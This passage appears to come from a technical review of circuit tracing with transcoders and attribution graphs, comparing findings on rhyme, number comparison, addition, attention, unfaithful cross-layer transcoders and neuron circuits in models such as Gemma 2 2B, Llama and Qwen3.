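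### Letters and rhymes

A common word is often a single token, so a language model has to learn the word's spelling indirectly. Lindsey and colleagues found features for properties such as "begins with the letter A" and "contains the letter i". These features are most common where spelling or sound matters, as in acronyms and rhymes.

The features often fit the task only roughly. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features specifically for rhymes in "-ent", but also features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", even though a rhyme such as "tent" doesn't end in "-en" or "-es".

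One explanation is that the model combines several rough rules. A rule for "-nt" raises "hint" as well as "tent". If the "-en" feature also gives some support to words that contain that sound without ending in it, "tent" gets support from both and scores highest. The other explanation is feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several features for a single feature of the model. Gemma or Llama might have one direction for rhymes with "bent", which the transcoder can only rebuild by adding up several of its own features.

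Lindsey and colleagues leave the question open. The usual intervention, suppressing the "-nt" feature by subtracting its decoder vector from the model's activations, wouldn't settle it, because "tent" should become less likely under either explanation. Training several transcoders of different sizes on the same model would be more informative. If the model uses the rough rules, they should appear in all of the transcoders. The model's mistakes might help too, since a model that adds up rough rules should sometimes rhyme "bent" with "hint". Settling the question wouldn't show when a model chooses its rhyme.

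### Which years can follow 1711?

The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" should be completed with a two-digit number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small without transcoders. They found that its last few MLPs raise the probability of end years after the start year. For each start year, individual neurons in these MLPs suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

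Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines the same task with a CLT of about 590,000 features and an L0 of 79. The researchers drew a graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years. For each feature $f$ in layer $\ell$, they calculated its direct contribution to the logit of each end year $t$:

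$$\text{attr}(f,t) = a_f \sum_{i=\ell}^{12} \big(d_f^{\,i}\big)^{\top} w_t$$

Here $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_f^{\,i}$ is its decoder vector for layer $i$, and $w_t$ is the unembedding vector of $t$. The table lists eight of the features Goodfire picked by hand. A dash means Goodfire gives no range.

| Feature | Start years that matter | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Little dependence | Above 12, especially above 60 |
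| Large numbers, second feature | Little dependence | Above about 15 |
| Narrow range | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| Single year | 11 only | Around 11 |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| Parity | Odd years | Even numbers |
| Multiples of five | – | Numbers ending in 0 or 5 |
| Last digit | Mostly years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 |

For 1711, a general preference for large numbers works well, because 88 of the 100 two-digit endings are later than 11. For 1790, the same preference would also promote 30 wrong answers, from 61 to 90. GPT-2 would need other features to correct this, but the 1711 graph contains only features active on 1711. Goodfire suggests that many other narrow features exist, each for a different range of start years.

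The small-number feature works against the task, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence on one of the outputs. The parity feature ranked 6th of 146 for the output "20", which is also surprising because 20 and 21 are equally valid answers. In ordinary text, the parity feature is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposition, with odd and even as one case. But it might instead be polysemantic, combining two unrelated patterns.

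The most influential CLT features depend less on the start year than the neurons that Hanna, Liu and Variengien described, and other features respond to a much narrower range of years than those neurons do. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from training transcoders to be sparse. The choice of prompt may also contribute. The 2023 study combined results from many prompts, and Goodfire says doing the same with CLT features might give a cleaner circuit.

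The labels are also uncertain. The first large-number feature hardly depends on the start year in Goodfire's calculation, but in ordinary text it is most active before the latest date in a sequence. The single-year feature is instead less specific in ordinary text, where it follows many numbers besides 11. Goodfire notes that the calculation treats each feature in isolation, although features interact in the model. It reports no interventions, so it has not tested how much GPT-2 relies on any of these features. The study does show that a CLT can find relevant features without the task-specific experiments that the earlier work required.

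### Adding numbers on a helix

Transcoders and other methods differ more on addition. Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs for addition contain "lookup table features" for particular combinations of inputs, such as Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a more regular structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models correctly answered between 77% and 98% of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

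In these models, the vector for a number $a$ lies close to a generalised helix:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

$B(a)$ contains nine numbers, one that grows with $a$ and a pair for each period $T$. The matrix $C$, which the researchers fitted to the data, places them in the model's much larger vector. Each pair gives a position on a circle. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. On the circle with period 2, the position shows whether the number is odd or even.

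Addition then becomes rotation, as on a clock. On the circle with period 10, adding 59 to 36 means moving nine marks on from mark 6, to mark 5. On the circle with period 100, it means moving 59 marks on from mark 36, to mark 95. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

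To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector. Inserting the original vector for the right number raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, about 86% as much. A nine-number summary from principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, raised it by up to 6.13. The helix therefore keeps most of what GPT-J uses for addition. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so the rotation remains a hypothesis.

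### How a transcoder can lose the circle

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs perfectly without following the MLP's rule. In a simplified example with only last digits, the ten digits lie on a circle, with digit $n$ at angle $\theta_n = 36° \times n$. The MLP receives the positions of digits $a$ and $b$ and outputs the position of the last digit of $a + b$.

Now build a transcoder feature for "6 plus 9". Its encoder vector combines the position of 6 for the first number with the position of 9 for the second. Multiplying this vector by the input gives

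$$p = \cos(\theta_a - \theta_6) + \cos(\theta_b - \theta_9)$$

For 6 and 9, $p$ is 2. If one digit is off by one, $p$ is at most $1 + \cos 36°$, or about 1.81. With a threshold of 1.9, the feature is active only for 6 plus 9, and its decoder vector can write the position of 5. A hundred such features, one for each pair of digits, match the MLP exactly, with only one active at a time.

Increasing either digit by one always rotates the MLP's output by 36°. In the transcoder, the same change turns one feature off and another on, and the training objective doesn't connect the two features. The hundred features could reproduce any other table of a hundred answers equally well, so getting addition right isn't evidence that they follow a rule.

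Training also favours the table. A feature for a direction on the output circle would be active on about half of all sums, which would raise L0. The trigonometric formula for the sum of two angles also requires multiplying values from both numbers, whereas a transcoder's encoder can only add up its inputs before applying a threshold. Lindsey and colleagues describe the result as "shattered" geometry. In this example, the circle still exists in the decoder vectors, and someone could find it by plotting all hundred together, but a graph for one sum contains only one of them.

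This may not be what happened in the real models. Anthropic found its lookup features in Haiku, while the helix comes from other models, and the joint report has no measurements comparing the two in a single model. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite earlier work that attributes arithmetic to many separate heuristics in particular neurons, and they say the clock method may be only one of several that a model combines. Some lookup features could therefore reflect real lookups.

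Gemma 2 2B is a poor choice for a direct comparison. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a larger Gemma 2 model splits numbers into single digits, so it needs extra steps to combine them. Llama 3.2 1B seems more suitable, since Llama 3.1 8B treats each number up to 999 as one token. A researcher could fit a helix to Llama 3.2 1B's activations, then check whether the open CLT's addition features lie along it.

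### Why a graph of 57 + 39 is not an algorithm

A second problem would remain even if the transcoder preserved the helix, because an attribution graph describes only one prompt. Suppose the graph for 57 + 39 contains a feature for "7 plus 9" that promotes answers ending in 6. A model with a complete addition table could produce this graph, as could one that rotates positions on a circle or one that has memorised only a few sums. These models would differ on other sums, such as 58 + 39, but the graph has no nodes for those sums and its edge weights don't apply to them.

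Testing a feature on many prompts solves part of the problem. Anthropic plotted the "6 plus 9" feature over 10,000 sums, and Goodfire tested features on many start years. This showed how each feature behaves in general, but Goodfire could still have missed any feature that is inactive on 1711. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided this by starting with all the numbers from 0 to 360 and looking for patterns that repeat across them, such as a period of 10, which can't be seen in the vector for a single number.

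Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from many prompts, or training new kinds of replacement model that keep related inputs close together. Merging requires matching positions between prompts. When Hanna and Mueller averaged feature effects over 24 sentences, they had to adapt the sentences by hand so that all had the same number of tokens and the same type of word in each position. Few ordinary texts meet that condition, but sums do if every number is a single token.

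## What makes a graph hard to read or to trust?

A graph is hard to read when much of the influence on its output comes from error nodes, when the decisive step happens in attention, or when nobody can tell what its features represent. A graph that is easy to read can still be wrong, because a transcoder may produce the right output through a computation that the model doesn't use.

### When errors block the path

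In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues write that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits, but they give no count. Draye and colleagues report an average replacement score of about 0.8 for Llama 3.2 1B, which means that roughly a fifth of the influence on the output starts in error nodes. Some prompts will score much lower. Published work on Gemma 2 2B seems to give no comparable figure, so readers have to calculate the score for each graph themselves.

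The score doesn't show where the errors enter, which can matter more than their total. Suppose a large error node feeds the Texas features on the word "Dallas". The path from Texas to Austin is still readable, but the graph can't explain what activated the Texas features. If the error node feeds the output directly instead, the graph may be missing a second route to the answer.

By default, circuit-tracer uses the sparsest Gemma PLTs, so someone whose graph is full of errors can load a less sparse set and trace the prompt again. The new graph will have more nodes to read, but if the path of interest is still there and the errors have shrunk, the path is more trustworthy.

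In January 2026, version 0.3.1 fixed a bug that had made the error nodes too large in graphs built with skip transcoders. Older skip-transcoder graphs therefore look worse than they should and are worth redrawing before anyone relies on them. The joint report's low scores for skip PLTs also predate the fix, and they may be too low if the team calculated them with the same code.

### What frozen attention hides

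Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The main edge in its attribution graph runs from the first "Sally" straight to the output. The model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show how it found the right word to copy. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

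The graph does not show why an attention head attended to a particular token or which heads carried the effect along a given edge.

To recover the reason, Kamath's team broke down the attention score, the number a head calculates for each earlier position before it converts the scores into weights. The score depends on the vector $r_q$ at the position that is looking (the query) and the vector $r_k$ at the position it looks at (the key). If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

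$$r_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_k \;=\; \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The formula leaves out constant and error terms. A reader can sort the feature pairs by the size of their contributions to see which ones led the head to attend to that position.

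Finding the responsible heads is harder, because an effect can pass through a chain of them. In a model with eight heads per layer, a vector that crosses ten layers can stay where it is or pass through one of eight heads at each step. That gives $9^{10}$ combinations, about 3.5 billion. The researchers avoided this problem by placing an SAE on the residual stream after every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can then pass through only one head at a time. The contribution of head $h$ is

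$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\cdot \mathrm{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the source and target features, $p_s$ and $p_t$ their positions, and $O_h V_h$ the matrix the head applies to what it copies.

Edges through MLPs were linear with transcoders, but this solution makes them nonlinear, so they may hold only for the exact prompt. The team had also tried replacing the attention layers with sparse networks, but the errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

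In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name combined two rules, attending to any name and specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" for these heads only, Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted other typical names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of the model's heads, and they suspect this is because later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending to the name. When they froze the other heads' attention, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough.

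The method also supplied information missing from the graph for the opposite of "petit". "Opposite" features at the end of the prompt influence the responsible heads, and suppressing these features made Haiku predict French words for "small" instead of "large". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to an option because "correct answer" features were active on it. The original graph showed only an edge from "B" to "B".

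The method explains a token's score, but the weight a head gives to that token also depends on the scores of the others. A score of 5 gets nearly all of the attention if the rest are 1, but little if another token scores 8. Features that lower another token's score can therefore determine where the head attends, and a person still has to look for them. A head's role on one prompt may also differ from its usual role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for investigating individual heads.

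Much of what remains unexplained in small models depends on attention, including the heads that carry a rhyme's sound to the end of a line and those that extract facts about familiar names. The nearest equivalent to Anthropic's method for an open model comes from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, and is available through Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. OpenMOSS keeps the transcoders and replaces attention with a second kind of sparse network called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), whose features appear as extra nodes. Clicking one of these nodes shows the query and key features that contributed most to it, singly and in pairs. Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a new graph of the Dallas prompt but give no replacement score. A score would be useful because this design resembles those in which Anthropic found that errors accumulated. The site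 offers these graphs only for Qwen3 1.7B, so users of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B must still work with frozen attention.

### Labels and groups

The conclusions people draw from a graph also depend on who labelled it. Nobody seems to have measured how often two researchers agree when they independently label and group the same graph. The closest thing to a test is *ADAG*, which automates labelling and grouping and compares its labels with one human expert's. It uses graphs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose nodes are MLP neurons, though the procedure would also work with transcoder features.

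For each node, the program calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation and how much the node contributed to each likely next token. It groups nodes that are similar in both respects, using the harmonic mean of the two similarities. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. This separates two nodes that both respond to "Dallas" if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Such opposites made up 10 to 14% of the pairs within groups when a standard clustering method was used, but at most 0.1% with the harmonic mean.

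The groups still overlap considerably. A division into 64 groups scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 (overlapping) to 1 (fully separate). A person also has to choose the number of groups.

To test the labels, the researchers gave them to a language model, which had to predict the numbers that the label was meant to summarise. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. On eight groups from the Dallas graph, the scores were as follows:

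| What the label describes | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The words a group responds to | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| The next tokens it promotes or suppresses | 0.648 | 0.812 |

This comparison favours the language model. The program wrote 20 labels for each group and kept the highest-scoring one, while the expert wrote one. For the second row, the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both wrote and scored the labels. With these advantages in mind, the results suggest that automatic labels can be about as informative as one expert's.

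A label can score well and still mislead about what a group does. The researchers also studied an unusual prompt in which a user in a hurry mentions five leftover pills. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as one would expect from the label. But switching off "medication safety deflection" instead lowered the rate from 28% to 0%, although its label would lead one to expect a rise. A third group was labelled "urgent medication reminders", but the researchers concluded from its effects that it had more to do with following instructions in general.

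Someone labeling from typical passages alone may also miss what caused an activation if they read only the text near the highlighted word. Beyond the first three layers, the eight words before a neuron's position explain less and less of its activation. This result is for neurons, and transcoder features may differ, but researchers label both from the same kind of evidence.

### A clear graph of the wrong mechanism

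As in the example of adding last digits, a transcoder can match an MLP's output without following the MLP's rule. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how training can produce such a mismatch, using a very simple model that turns every number in a list into its absolute value:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these two features for each entry. Olah then made one list, $(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The faithful solution needs three active features for this list, but the transcoder learned a sparser solution in which a single feature recognises the whole list and writes out the answer. The transcoder had memorised the list, even though the model processes it like any other input.

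The two solutions respond differently to small changes. In the model, slightly increasing the second entry does not change the first entry of the output. With the memorised feature, it does, because all three entries feed the same feature. Olah therefore added a penalty for any difference between the transcoder's derivatives and the model's, and the memorised feature disappeared. He describes the work as very preliminary and adds that a perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, because superposition would blur the derivatives.

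An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the model's state after every layer, which limits how far its computation can stray from the model's. The limit is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which also has to match every layer's output but can compute a late layer's output directly from what it read at an early layer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the consequences on a two-layer model that its researchers wired by hand. The inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1. The model has to determine whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer makes the two comparisons with four neurons,

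$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and its second layer combines them with $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. For example:

| $a, b, c, d$ | First layer: $e, f, g, h$ | Second layer: $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 (both pairs differ) |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

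The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and write the results of both layers at once. The other four activate when one of the pairs is equal. A graph would therefore lead directly from the inputs to $i$, but in the model $i$ depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks it. PLTs trained on the same data did learn the second step, because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer.

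The training objective favours this shortcut because an active CLT feature can write to one more layer with little or no added penalty. Anthropic's recipe penalises the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so two vectors of length 1 incur a penalty of $\sqrt 2$, about 1.41, instead of 2, and $N$ of them incur $\sqrt N$. TopK limits only the number of active features, so the extra vectors don't count towards the limit. Activating a new feature in a later layer adds more to the penalty in Anthropic's recipe and uses up one of the allowed active features in TopK.

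If this happens in language models too, an unusually large share of a CLT's computation should happen in its early layers. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while PLTs trained the same way had similar numbers in all layers. The team then traced 60 prompts (45 according to a figure caption) on Gemma 2 2B with an open CLT and with Google DeepMind's PLTs. All layers of the PLTs contributed about equally to the top prediction, whereas almost all of the CLT's contribution came from its first two layers.

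The Gemma result fits the theory, but a faithful CLT would also lean towards early layers, because it is supposed to show a lasting concept once, in the layer where the concept first appears. The researchers acknowledge that such a feature can look identical to a shortcut. A CLT also doesn't always skip the model's middle layers. Gemma's Dallas graph came from a CLT and has Texas features there.

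### Did Gemma memorise the MIT license?

The team's most detailed example is the MIT license, a standard software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B correctly continues with "sell". In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs, so the model seems to combine general grammar with a memorised detail. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" features connect mostly to features in the first two layers that identify single words or are active almost everywhere, as if Gemma had only memorised the text.

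The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, so they aren't specific to the license. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" in the real license and had a similar effect in an invented one. These results make it likely that Gemma represents the grammatical form. But the two features named are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the model's last, so suppressing them could change the form of the verb however Gemma had arrived at it. The researchers concede that the CLT may be accurate for this text and that the intermediate steps may be artifacts of the PLTs.

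One reader of the post thought the license example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The team replied that missing such middle-layer features was the problem, and that it was collecting more cases. Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested giving the toy model numbers other than 1 and −1. The team liked the idea but wanted a stricter standard, since two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently. The stricter standard is important for finding out whether a model calculates or looks up its answers, though the reader's test would be more useful to someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour.

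The fix the team considers most promising is to penalise each decoder vector separately, so that $N$ vectors incur a penalty of $N$. But a commenter who tried this while training CLTs for Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let features write only to nearby layers. With a span of five layers, a CLT for Gemma would need at most 130 decoder matrices instead of 351, and training it would also take less compute. The team had not tested either option.

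Until someone does, readers can use the direction of the bias to judge a CLT graph. The bias removes intermediate steps, and there is no reason to expect it to add false ones, so the Texas features in a CLT graph remain good evidence of an intermediate step. A direct edge from Dallas to Austin is weaker evidence of a shortcut in the model, because the CLT may have created the shortcut.

### Tracing the neurons themselves

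Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided the problem of unfaithful transcoders by tracing circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons, which need no training and leave no reconstruction error. Arora's team argues that earlier researchers, who had largely dismissed neurons as too numerous and too polysemantic for circuit tracing, had used them badly.

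Earlier comparisons with SAEs often used the entries of an MLP's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, one step earlier. They also switched to a different method for estimating each neuron's importance, RelP, which treats attention patterns and other non-linear parts as constants, much as circuit-tracer does, and needs one backward pass.

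Neurons need one correction that transcoder features don't. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers calculated from the same input. Doubling the input quadruples the product, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives twice the true activation. RelP halves the result so that the contributions add up to the activation.

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" and not "has". For each of four sentence types, the researchers chose the most important neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. They measured faithfulness much as Hanna and Mueller had, but fixed everything outside the circuit at its average instead of switching it off. They also measured completeness, the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when the circuit is fixed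 and everything else works normally. The ideal is 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. (This measure has nothing to do with the completeness score of an attribution graph.)

About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. Circuits built from MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger. In an appendix, the team repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B with SAEs of two sizes. Neurons again did far better than MLP outputs and came close to the SAEs.

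The researchers also repeated Anthropic's Dallas study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", 257 neurons passed their threshold for importance. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Anthropic found in Haiku. Changing any group except "state" altered the top answer, and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states.

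They then tested one neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on 50 questions about state capitals. Suppressing this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This evidence is more systematic than the evidence for Gemma, which comes from two cities.

These results are evidence against the assumption that only a learned dictionary can reveal the steps in a model's reasoning. They also support Arora and colleagues' request that every new kind of dictionary be compared with plain neurons. The group says that Anthropic had compared CLTs only with neurons selected by how active they were, not by how much they affected the output.

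The case against transcoders is weaker, because the benchmark compares neurons with SAEs. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison on Gemma 3, sparse graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than those built from transcoders. A small circuit can also be hard to understand. The team set aside 234 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit, had already excluded 12 others by hand, and chose a steering strength for each group. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method also treats attention patterns as constants, so a neuron graph of the "Aunt Sally" prompt would still not show why the model attended to "Sally".

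## Do the differences come from the models or from the transcoders?

The differences probably come from both, and also from the way researchers searched for features. When a mechanism appears in Haiku but not in Gemma 2 2B, the smaller model may lack it, or the transcoders may have missed it. The evidence for a real difference between the models is strongest for planning, because tests that use no transcoders also find less of it in small models. The evidence is much weaker for refusal, because the open Gemma 2 transcoders approximate the base model, and refusal comes from later training.

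### Four explanations

Haiku is presumably much larger than Gemma 2 2B, and Anthropic trained it to answer users. The tools differed too. Anthropic's CLT had 30 million features, while the open Gemma CLTs have 426,000 and 2.5 million. Anthropic found its features by tracing back from an output, and some researchers working on small models used other methods. Each of these differences could explain a missing mechanism, and each leads to a different prediction:

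| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models of the same family have the mechanism, whatever transcoders researchers use |
| Training | The instruction-tuned model has it, and the base model of the same size doesn't |
| Transcoder size and quality | A better transcoder reveals it in the same model |
| Search method | Another way of choosing features reveals it with the same model and transcoder |

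Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a small model might have a weak form of the mechanism that only a very good transcoder would show.

### Evidence about size and training

Tests of what a model writes don't depend on transcoders. The smallest Qwen3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study always wrote "a" where "an" was correct, so no transcoder could have revealed a working mechanism for choosing "an". Jacopin copied Gemma's activations at a line break, also without using transcoders, and found no sign of a stored rhyme.

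Training matters as well as size. When Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an" from 1.7 billion parameters up. The tuned models were much better at choosing "is" over "are" in sentences that required subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the first task resembles ordinary text, while the second involves maths, which instruction tuning emphasises.

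In a Spanish test, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun they had not yet written, such as "pulpo" (octopus). No model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. The graphs contained far fewer planning features than those for "a" and "an", although the prompts had almost the same format. Since the models and transcoders were the same in both tests, size alone can't explain the difference. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3 is weak in Spanish, but the transcoders may also cover Spanish poorly.

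They also suggest why some kinds of training might encourage planning. In initial training, a model predicts each word of an existing text and is then given the correct word, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes, so poor planning does more harm. If this hypothesis is right, later training could explain part of the difference between Haiku and a base model.

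### Features that transcoders miss

A model can have a feature that its transcoders don't show. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this with Chinese measure words, which come between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "three loaves of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun, so the model has to represent the noun before writing the measure word. In graphs for ten sentences, they found features for upcoming nouns such as "bird" and "painting", but often no feature for the measure word the model wrote.

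They then suppressed one sentence's noun features and strengthened those from another. The output switched to the expected measure word in about 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. When they froze all other features, the effect was about half as large. Much of the effect therefore seems to pass through later steps, which may include measure-word features that the transcoders missed. The test used only ten sentences, but researchers could use the same comparison to look for missing steps in Gemma.

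In the subtraction sentences, features for the number 1 were more common than features for larger numbers. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell whether Qwen3 lacks those other features or the transcoders missed them.

*Gemma Scope* (2024) gives possible reasons why Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 transcoders did worse than its SAEs, including that the code had mistakes or that transcoders work less well on larger models or on newer designs such as Gemma 2's. If transcoders do get worse as models grow, a larger model's graph could miss more even if the model has more mechanisms.

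So far, a larger CLT has not revealed a rhyme plan in Gemma. Jacopin repeated the newline test with the CLT of 2.5 million features. The injected word opened 366 of 720 new lines, but no line ended in the injected rhyme. The same people trained both Gemma CLTs, so this is a fairly direct test of transcoder size, although Jacopin injected a different word at a different strength with each CLT.

### Did the steering effect follow the transcoder?

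Jacopin ran seven steering tests, five on Qwen3 and one each on Gemma and Llama. The table shows the injected word's probability before and after the strongest intervention in each test. The last column shows the change in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.

| Model and rhyme | CLT features per layer | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
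| Gemma 2 2B, "-out" | 16k | $4.8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.482 | 9,974,880 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, "-ee" | 33k | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.853 | 806,260 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, "-ation" | 16k | $2.7\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0091 | 33,860 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, "-teen" | 20k | $2.9\times10^{-8}$ | $4.5\times10^{-6}$ | 157 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, "-teen" | 20k | $1.1\times10^{-7}$ | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | 16.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, "-ation" | 20k | $2.7\times10^{-7}$ | $1.5\times10^{-6}$ | 5.4 | 1.7 |
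| Qwen3 1.7B, "-ation" | 20k | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | $8.2\times10^{-7}$ | 3.8 | 1.3 |

The ratios differ by more than six orders of magnitude. Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder, not the model. But he tested Gemma and Llama only with CLTs from Hanna, Piotrowski and their co-authors, and Qwen3 only with CLTs from BlueLightAI, so a difference between model families could explain the results just as well.

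If the transcoders are responsible, sparsity is a more likely reason than the number of features. The Gemma and Llama CLTs had between 179 and 390 active features at each position, while the Qwen3 CLTs had between 8,735 and 55,116. With so many active, each feature may contribute very little. The number of features doesn't explain the differences. Qwen3 0.6B has 28 layers, so its 20k CLT has about 560,000 features, more than the Gemma and Llama CLTs in the table.

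Qwen3 0.6B is the only model in the table with two CLTs. For the "-ation" rhyme, Jacopin chose the injected feature by the same rule in both, and the ratio was 33,860 with the 16k CLT and 5.4 with the 20k one. This comparison is better evidence that the transcoder matters, because the model and rhyme are the same.

The choice of feature mattered at least as much. Jacopin had injected the feature whose decoder vector was closest to the target word, "myself". When he instead injected the top feature for the word's rhyme group, the ratio for the 16k CLT was only 3.5. For the "-teen" rhyme, the rhyme-group feature worked three times better than the word-specific one, so neither way of choosing a feature is always best.

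### Why ratios over tiny baselines mislead

With a ratio of 33,860, the word's probability was still below 1%. Gemma's ratio was 12 times Llama's, but the injected word ended up more likely in Llama because it started from a higher baseline. The baseline also limits the ratio, since a word that starts with a probability of 0.1 can become at most ten times as likely, even if steering works perfectly.

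Small changes in a rare word's score produce large ratios because models convert logits to probabilities exponentially. If steering raises the log-odds by $\Delta$, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\Delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a very unlikely word, $p'/p$ is close to $e^{\Delta}$. Raising the log-odds by 5 makes such a word about 148 times as likely, which takes it from 1 in 10 million to about 15 in a million, so a reader would still almost never see it in the output. The same change would raise a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.94, a ratio of only 9.4. The largest effect in the table is about 13 times the smallest in log-odds, but 2.6 million times the smallest as a ratio.

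Random features can also produce large ratios. When Jacopin injected them in the three tests with the strongest effects, they often made common words such as "that" and "myself" 10 to 200 times as likely. The four lowest ratios in the table are below 200, so those effects may depend little on which features were chosen.

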